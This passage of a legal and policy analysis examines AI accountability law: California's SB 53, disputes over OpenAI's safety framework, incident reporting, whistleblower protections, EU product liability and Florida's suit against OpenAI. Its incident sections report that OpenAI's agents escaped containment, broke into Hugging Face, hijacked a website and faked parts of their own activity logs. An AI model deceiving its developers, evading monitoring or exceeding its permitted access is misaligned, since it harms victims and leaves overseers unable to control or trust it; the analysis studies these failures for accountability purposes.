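- If it knew the claim was false, it has broken the law by lying.

A violation may therefore show either carelessness or bad faith, and a court or regulator should say which it has found.

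An objection posted under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on LessWrong is similar to O'Neill's point about candour. If a firm can get into trouble for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, it is safest saying nothing about the subject in interviews and blog posts. The exception for reasonable statements reduces that danger. A large developer also cannot stay silent altogether, because it must publish the framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments.

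Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable, describing the law as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. But it also calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and assess firms' claims.

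### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, and its chief executive said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The group said the framework required extra safeguards at this level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

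OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks unaided. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

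The accusation raises two legal questions. The first is whether OpenAI complied with its framework, which depends on what the text required and how autonomous the model was. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a firm that honestly misreads its framework can still break it. The second is whether OpenAI misled anyone by declaring that it had complied, and here the exception could protect it.

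OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the safety report it published with the model, before the accusation. That makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide the omission. It also suggests that someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem before the release, when the company could still have amended the framework openly. Earlier drafts of the framework and internal release checklists would help show which reading the staff had been using. If the checklists for "high" risk models had always included the extra safeguards, and somebody removed those safeguards from the list shortly before the launch, the claim of ambiguity would look like an excuse.

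The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A law that holds firms to their own written commitments gives them a reason to write vague ones. A regulator could respond by interpreting unclear terms in a safety framework against the firm that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. A large buyer can also ask, before signing, for a clearer version that states each trigger and the safeguard it requires precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the firm has complied.

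### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the law did not clearly require a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

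The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. Nobody was hurt in the attack, so only the fourth could apply. It has three elements:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
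3. The way it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted in July that the attack met all three. On the first, they noted that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of concealment grew stronger in late August, when outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had spoken about two weeks before that report.

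The second element is probably easier to satisfy than some accounts suggest. The law excludes only tests meant to provoke the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nonetheless describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the hardest to meet, since a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One could answer that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe, so a successful one is evidence of greater risk. The more practical difficulty is that the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. If it decides that the risk has not, it sends no report, and the state may never learn of the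 incident.

For the same reason, an overseer can learn little from a developer's silence. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, but that other firms might have had them too. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Even a mandatory report would not have informed the public directly. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law and does not require the state's first anonymised summary until January 2027.

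### Proposals to close the gap

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report any event involving deception or loss of control. Developers would also report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. The duty would cover unreleased models, because developers often run their strongest models internally with fewer safeguards. To keep the burden manageable, a firm could send a short notice at first and a full account once it had dealt with the problem.

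The contents of the report matter as much as the threshold. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to ask when the firm detected the problem, how long it took to respond, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. With those answers, an overseer could begin to tell whether the fault was unforeseeable or staff had ignored a warning.

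They also see a risk that a reporting duty would encourage wilful blindness. If a firm has to report only what its own risk assessments uncover, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a minimum standard of testing.

OpenAI called for a stronger law too. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security rules throughout a model's development.

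The definition fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it may not fit the compromise that OpenAI's staff found in an internal service on 5 July. An overseer would have wanted to know about that compromise, since staff found it six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The state would learn nothing from monitoring unless developers also had to report what they found.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it, which invites suspicion about its motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect established firms from smaller competitors, but added that the rules might still be necessary. Lawmakers can judge the proposal without deciding why OpenAI made it. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed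 fuller reporting of serious incidents as a goal California had to achieve.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks. Illinois has passed a similar law, and Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident in identical words. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in each state.

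The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Makers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Firms that sign the voluntary code of practice also send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each model.

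| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force and enforceable |
| Who sees the safety framework | The public, with permitted cuts | The public | The AI Office, for firms that sign the code |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
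| Who can add detail to the rules | Mostly the legislature | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out the difference between the 72-hour and 15-day reporting deadlines, which could matter a great deal if the laws covered early warnings. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to its agents on 27 June. Under a 72-hour rule, a report would have reached the state by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Under a 15-day rule, it could have arrived on 12 July, during the attack. Neither law clearly covers such a warning now, but New York could find it easier to adapt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules under the Act as well as to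 enforce it.

The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would seem to qualify, but the Act covers models that a firm places on the European market, so it may not cover a research prototype. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a firm for giving misleading answers. Those powers make the European rules better suited to checking a firm's honesty. The American laws make more information public, so watchdogs such as the Midas Project can compare a firm's promises with its conduct.

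### Why proof of concealment tends to come from inside

Outsiders can often discover that something went wrong. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Koch and two other campaigners cite such cases in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) as evidence that OpenAI discloses incidents only after others find them. But a victim's server logs cannot show when the firm's managers learned of an attack or why they kept quiet. That evidence is in the firm's messages and its employees' memories, as it was in the Boeing case.

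*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the federal securities regulator 7%. Journalists, other regulators and other outsiders exposed the rest. In health care, however, employees exposed 41% of the frauds. Insiders there can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, which suggests that many employees elsewhere know about frauds but have too little reason to risk reporting them.

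Employees who speak out about an AI developer can have a good deal to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the employees was legal.

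### Who has protection

SB 53 fills part of that gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it adds to California's general whistleblower statute, which already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a responsible person at the firm. SB 53 makes false statements about catastrophic risk illegal, so the general statute now protects employees who report such statements. SB 53 also protects "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law.

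| Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee, to the attorney general | The firm lied about following its safety framework | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it |
| A covered employee, to the attorney general | A danger of catastrophe that breaks no law | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Another employee, to the attorney general | The same danger | Probably not |
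| A contractor or outside evaluator, to the attorney general | Either the lie or the danger | Generally no, though a court might treat a long-term contractor as an employee |
| Any employee, to a newspaper | Either the lie or the danger | Not expressly |

The San Francisco Public Press is more pessimistic, reporting that only employees in safety roles have any protection. That seems to overlook the general statute, which covers every employee who reports an illegal act. But it draws a useful comparison with other industries. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and they cover safety hazards whether or not anyone has broken a law. An early draft of SB 53 included contractors, but legislators removed them in the last weeks before the vote.

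The exclusion matters because AI developers often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. A contractor who finds that a published safety result is false may have the best evidence of a lie but be the least protected in reporting it. Even covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's threshold. The danger from a new technology is hard to estimate, and someone who expects 20 deaths rather than 50 may hesitate to come forward.

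Under SB 53, developers may not prevent covered employees from making protected reports, so a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop them from going to the attorney general. Such an agreement could still deter them from speaking to a journalist or an outside evaluator. The Public Press adds that the law does not mention threats to take back shares, which is how OpenAI pressured departing staff in 2024.

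Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send each person who uses it monthly updates on the firm's response, and give their boards a quarterly summary. A dated report can later expose bad faith, because a manager who received it cannot easily claim ignorance. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that a firm may be able to work out who sent a report, and that nothing explicitly forbids it from trying.

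New York's final Act leaves out the whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there rely on a general state law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the employee does not predict 50 deaths. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further by covering contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

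### The dismissals at OpenAI

There are no official figures yet on how often employees of AI companies have used California's protections. The attorney general's first anonymized annual summary of their reports is due in January 2027. The public evidence consists mostly of disputes in which the employer and the employee give different reasons for a dismissal.

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers denied breaking the rules. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack.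 He said talking to METR was part of his job. Koch and his co-authors add that Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and that Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The researchers believe OpenAI removed them because it put its corporate interests before safety. To test the company's explanation, an investigator would have to establish what they shared and what the rules allowed. Korbak's messages to METR would be the best evidence in his case, and METR should have its own copies. The investigator could compare them with the written policy at the time and look at how OpenAI treated staff who shared similar material with other outside firms. If OpenAI had only warned those people, its explanation would be harder to believe.

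Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not protect him. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the firm, but not to a private nonprofit like METR. Outside investigators therefore depend on staff whom the firm may be able to punish for talking to them. The three researchers said that their dismissal had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. It could have that effect whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

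A large buyer can reduce this problem without waiting for a new law. Its contract can require the developer to let employees and contractors speak to the buyer's auditor about safety, and to release them from any confidentiality agreement that would prevent it. The contract should also name someone outside the developer who will receive their reports.

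## Setting liability for defects and for deception

Suppose a patient dies because the hospital's X-ray program missed a tumour, and an engineer's report shows that the seller had known about the fault for months. Lawyers could argue that the program was defective, or that the seller deceived the people relying on it. A defect is easier to prove because the lawyers don't have to show what the seller knew, but deception can bring much larger penalties.

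### Matching legal routes to failures

The table gives the main routes in American law, where the details vary between states.

| Route | Failure it fits best | What someone must prove | Who brings the claim | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Technical unreliability | A defect in the product caused the injury | The injured person | Test results, error logs, safer designs |
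| Negligence | Carelessness | The firm took less care than a reasonable firm would, and this caused the harm | The injured person | Test plans, industry practice, ignored warnings |
| Consumer-deception law | Bad faith and some carelessness | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer | Usually a regulator, sometimes customers | Advertisements, and the test results the firm had when they appeared |
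| Fraud | Bad faith | The firm knew its statement was false and meant people to rely on it, and the claimant did so and suffered a loss | The person deceived | Dated messages and drafts |
| Punitive damages | Bad faith and the worst carelessness | Another claim has succeeded, and the firm acted with deceit, malice or conscious disregard of danger | Whoever won the other claim | Proof that managers knew |

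Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This rule suits an unreliable program whose seller was honest, but it mostly covers injuries and damaged property. If the hospital finds the fault in time and spends $300,000 having old scans reread, it will usually need a contract claim to recover the money. A written warranty that the program misses no more than 2 tumours in 100 would let it do so without proving that anyone was careless or dishonest.

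For negligence, the court compares the firm's conduct with what a reasonable firm would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand put the comparison as a formula. A firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. If testing the program on older scanners would have removed a 1% chance of $50 million in harm, the expected loss without the test was $500,000. The test would have cost $200,000, so skipping it was careless. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but a firm's budgets and test plans can show that a precaution was cheap.

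Fraud is the hardest of these civil claims to prove, because the claimant has to show that the firm knew its statement was false and that the claimant relied on it. A hospital that never read a vendor's brochure, for example, cannot claim that the brochure deceived it. Regulators who use consumer-deception statutes usually need to prove neither knowledge nor reliance, so a penalty under such a statute is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a fraud judgment. In Florida, a firm can be penalized for a "willful" violation if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive, which means carelessness is enough.

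The standard of proof matters too. Suppose a court thinks there is a 70% chance that a manager had read the engineer's report before approving the brochure. That is enough for an ordinary civil claim, which only has to be more likely true than not. It would probably not be enough for punitive damages, which in many states require "clear and convincing" evidence, and certainly not for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

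### The European Union's new rules on defects

European Union law has made claims about defective software easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

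The directive lists software as a product. Lawyers had disputed whether its 1985 predecessor covered software. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies as part of a business. If a defective AI model makes the X-ray program defective, a patient can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the program's seller. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's program and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. None of these firms can use contract terms to escape liability to the patient.

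A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the firm presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can go on learning after release. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property or loss of personal data. The directive does not cover the hospital's own costs or a lie that causes none of these harms.

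A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It can usually also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. But this second defence does not apply to software still under the manufacturer's control if an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, caused the defect.

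Patients seldom have the evidence to prove a defect in a complex program, so the directive sets out a procedure for getting it:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the firm to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and can require the firm to present the material in an understandable form.
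3. If the firm fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the program was defective.
4. If the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
5. The firm can try to rebut either presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that the program was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury.

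These presumptions make it much less useful for a firm to withhold evidence of a fault, but they may do little to expose a lie. Suppose the seller has an email proving that its managers knew about the missed tumours. Under strict liability, the seller owes the patient the same compensation whether they knew or not. It may prefer to lose on the presumption and keep the email hidden, because the email could support a fraud claim or a criminal charge. Judges therefore need a separate penalty for firms that defy disclosure orders, and the penalties available depend on each country's procedural law.

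EU members had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by June only about a third had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* adds that the drafts already differ meaningfully. Some variation is legitimate, since countries may restrict the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and national law decides which non-financial losses a patient can recover. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private firm. She would have to rely on judges to interpret the older national law in light of the new rules, or sue the state for its delay.

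The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that a firm was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a firm's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The EU therefore has common rules for defective AI products but leaves negligence and fraud claims mostly to national law.

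### American suits that plead both

American claimants often allege defect and deception in the same lawsuit, so they can still win compensation if they cannot prove what the firm knew. Megan Garcia did this in 2024 when she sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

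The speech question could decide many such cases. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal on that question, arguing that civil liability can threaten free speech just as regulation can. Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled.

Free speech is a stronger defence to claims of defect than to claims of deception. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a court may be reluctant to call them a design defect. But the US Constitution does not protect false advertising, so a firm that lies about its chatbot's safety would remain liable for the lie.

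Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Rinkerman (2026) calls this the first lawsuit of its kind by a state, and notes that Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, gross negligence, deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, and has collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

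Florida's complaint includes evidence about both the system and the firm. It cites an international study in which about 45% of answers about the news from several companies' chatbots contained errors or misrepresentations, which is evidence that the products are unreliable. The complaint also alleges that Altman pushed out the model ChatGPT-4o without sufficient safety review, over warnings from OpenAI's scientists. This allegation is about whether the firm took enough care. To prove deception, Florida would need to connect those warnings to particular public statements, such as OpenAI's line that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and show that whoever approved the statements knew they were false.

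The fraud count is weaker on that point than its title suggests. It alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Florida's Supreme Court has defined fraudulent misrepresentation as requiring knowledge that the statement was false, and "should have known" describes carelessness. OpenAI could also argue that a general promise of safety is too vague to be false, and that ChatGPT displays a warning that it makes mistakes.

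OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The company argued that the complaint raised questions of federal law because it cited a federal children's privacy statute. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and had mentioned the statute as one example of unfair conduct. The federal court agreed that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

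Private suits give a better idea of how OpenAI might defend itself on the merits. In one, a woman says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a second case, in which a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company. OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen the shooting may answer a negligence claim. It is less useful against a claim that OpenAI advertised safety it knew it had not achieved, because that claim depends on what OpenAI knew about its product, not what it knew about one user.

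On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and forbid the company to misrepresent its safety (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). As evidence, the motion cites the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Uthmeier says the company lacks the ability to regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). Independent safeguards might address that complaint, which is about competence. Only the proposed ban on misrepresentation concerns honesty. The motion appears to be still pending.

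If the case reaches trial, the judge should ask the jury to decide separately whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and whether OpenAI knew its statements were false. A single verdict for Florida on all ten counts, or a settlement without admissions, would leave other buyers unsure whether OpenAI had lied.

### How large a penalty has to be

The calculation for a testing laboratory tempted to file a false report also applies to a firm tempted to hide a fault. To deter the firm, the penalty *F*, multiplied by the probability *p* that the firm has to pay it, must exceed the gain *G*:

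*p* × *F* > *G*, so *F* > *G* ÷ *p*

To deter a firm that would gain $50 million by hiding a defect and has a 10% chance of being penalized, the penalty must exceed $500 million. That chance depends on proof as well as discovery, so a regulator who discovers 20% of such lies and proves half of them penalizes only 10%. Better protection for whistleblowers might raise that to 25%, and a penalty just over $200 million would then be enough. Delay raises the penalty needed. If the firm expects to pay in five years and could earn 10% a year on the money meanwhile, the $500 million becomes about $805 million.

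The legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied similar reasoning to civil damages in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). In their analysis, a firm takes the right amount of care if it expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes. When it sometimes escapes liability, the court should divide the harm, *H*, by the probability of liability and award the excess over compensation as punitive damages:

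Total damages = *H* ÷ *p*

Punitive damages = *H* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If a hidden fault causes $20 million of harm and the seller has a 25% chance of being held liable, total damages should be $80 million, of which $60 million is punitive. On average the seller then pays $20 million for each such fault. Polinsky and Shavell warn against higher damages. For example, a firm certain to pay $80 million for $20 million of harm might spend too much on precautions or withdraw a program that saves lives.

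Their multiplier depends on the firm's chance of escaping liability, not on how badly it behaved. They would apply a large multiplier to a hidden fault but none to a program that fails in front of a room full of doctors. This is a good reason to punish concealment heavily. It also implies extra damages for honest or careless faults that tend to go unnoticed, whereas American courts reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct.

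The two calculations can give different results because one starts from the firm's gain and the other from the victims' harm. With harm of $20 million and a 10% chance of liability, Polinsky and Shavell's formula sets damages at $200 million. A seller that stood to gain $50 million would still expect to profit from lying, because its expected damages would be only $20 million. Polinsky and Shavell base damages on harm because a useful activity, such as running a railway, may be worth continuing if its benefits exceed the damage it does. They make an exception for gains that society has no reason to value, and money from misled customers is such a gain. For deliberate deception, a court should therefore divide the larger of the gain and the harm by the probability of liability.

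American courts cannot always award that much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards of punitive damages above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine to one, total damages are ten times the harm, which is enough when the chance of liability is at least 10%. If the chance were 2%, the formula would require a ratio of 49 to one. Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater, but raises or removes the limit for some of the worst conduct.

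### Counting violations

Statutes often cap the penalty for each violation, so the total depends on how many violations a court counts. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. California's separate suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on an older law and seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley reports. Florida is asking for up to $10,000.

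| Penalty | One violation | 80 violations | One million violations | Violations needed to exceed $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (maximum) | $1 million | $80 million | Not a realistic count | More than 500 |
| Florida's suit (maximum) | $10,000 | $800,000 | $10 billion | More than 50,000 |
| California's suit, per defendant | $2,500 | $200,000 | $2.5 billion | More than 200,000 |

SB 53 has the highest penalty per violation but may be the weakest deterrent of the three. Its wording suggests that violations are counted by document, statement or incident, and a firm might have only a handful of these. A firm that earned $50 million from one false statement would pay at most $1 million, and if it had a 10% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be $100,000.

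The older consumer laws can produce much larger total penalties if a court counts each customer or each misleading message. In the middle column, by contrast, the penalty would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size even if each of the 80-odd losses of control it reported to California were a violation, which is far from certain.

In a California case about surgical mesh, the size of the penalty depended on how the court counted violations. The state accused Johnson & Johnson of hiding the implants' risks from doctors and patients. The trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading marketing communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeal court removed the violations based on sales staff's conversations, because the state had not proved what the staff said, and upheld about $302 million. If the judge had treated the whole marketing campaign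 as one violation, the maximum penalty would have been $2,500. An overseer who suspects deception should therefore record how many people received each statement, and when.

Legislators can avoid the counting problem by tying the maximum fine to a firm's revenue. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for makers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is €600 million.

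### Whether heavy penalties encourage concealment

A firm that discovers its own fault can report it or hide it, and heavy penalties may make hiding it more attractive. Suppose the seller of the X-ray program owes $20 million in compensation and faces a $30 million fine for carelessness. Reporting the fault would cost the firm the full $50 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding it would cost an average of $5 million plus a tenth of any extra penalty for concealment. Reporting would be cheaper only if the concealment penalty exceeded $450 million. If legislators raised the fine for carelessness to $80 million, the concealment penalty would have to exceed $900 million.

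So the objection holds for heavy penalties for the fault itself when a firm pays them whether or not it reports the fault. But if firms that report promptly pay compensation and no fine, the seller compares a sure payment of $20 million with the expected cost of hiding the fault.

| Fine for carelessness | Extra penalty needed for concealment, without leniency | With the fine waived for firms that report |
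|---|---|---|
| $30 million | More than $450 million | More than $150 million |
| $80 million | More than $900 million | More than $100 million |

If firms that report their own faults are excused the fine, a larger fine encourages honesty, because only firms that hide faults risk paying it. Concealment still needs a separate penalty, because having to compensate victims gives a firm a reason to keep quiet. Waiving the compensation too would make reporting even cheaper, but victims would bear the loss.

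The best-known precedent comes from price-fixing, where the US Department of Justice began in 1993 to guarantee immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will do so first. A developer hiding a fault has no such rival, but its employees can create the same pressure to confess if they have protection and a reason to report.

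Leniency should be available only to a firm that reports a problem before the overseer or a journalist finds it. The firm should also have to hand over its records, warn its customers and compensate victims. SB 53's penalty section does not provide for such leniency, though a court could treat a prompt report as making a violation less severe. If firms could receive leniency repeatedly for the same fault, they would have little reason to be careful.

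### Firms that cannot pay

No penalty can take more than a firm has. A start-up with $30 million in assets and a 10% chance of discovery expects to lose at most $3 million, whether the fine is $30 million or $500 million. If it stands to gain $50 million, the fine cannot deter it even if discovery is certain, unless the court can also recover the gain. The problem is smaller for the largest developers. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion. A $500 million fine would be about 0.06% of that, although a firm's valuation is not the cash it has available to pay a fine.

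A large buyer can require a small developer to carry insurance or deposit money before the contract begins. Under the EU directive, an injured patient who gets nothing from a bankrupt model developer can claim the full amount from the firm that sold the finished program. The directive also lets countries use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones for cases in which every liable firm is insolvent.

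Insurance works better for defects than for deception. An insurer that may have to pay for missed tumours has reason to ask for test results and charge more for a poorly tested program. If it can't check the program, the insured firm may take less care because the insurer will pay. Policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and states such as California and Florida restrict insurance against punitive damages because it would remove much of their deterrent effect. The exclusion can leave a deceived patient uncompensated, so a buyer could ask for a policy under which the insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from the firm. Buyers should also check that the policy covers AI, because in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

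A fine on a company also falls on its shareholders, and the executives who chose to deceive may have left with their bonuses. Making those executives personally liable addresses this problem. Florida wants Altman to pay for what it calls his reckless and wilful conduct, but it left him out of the fraud count, so it would have to win against him on its other claims.

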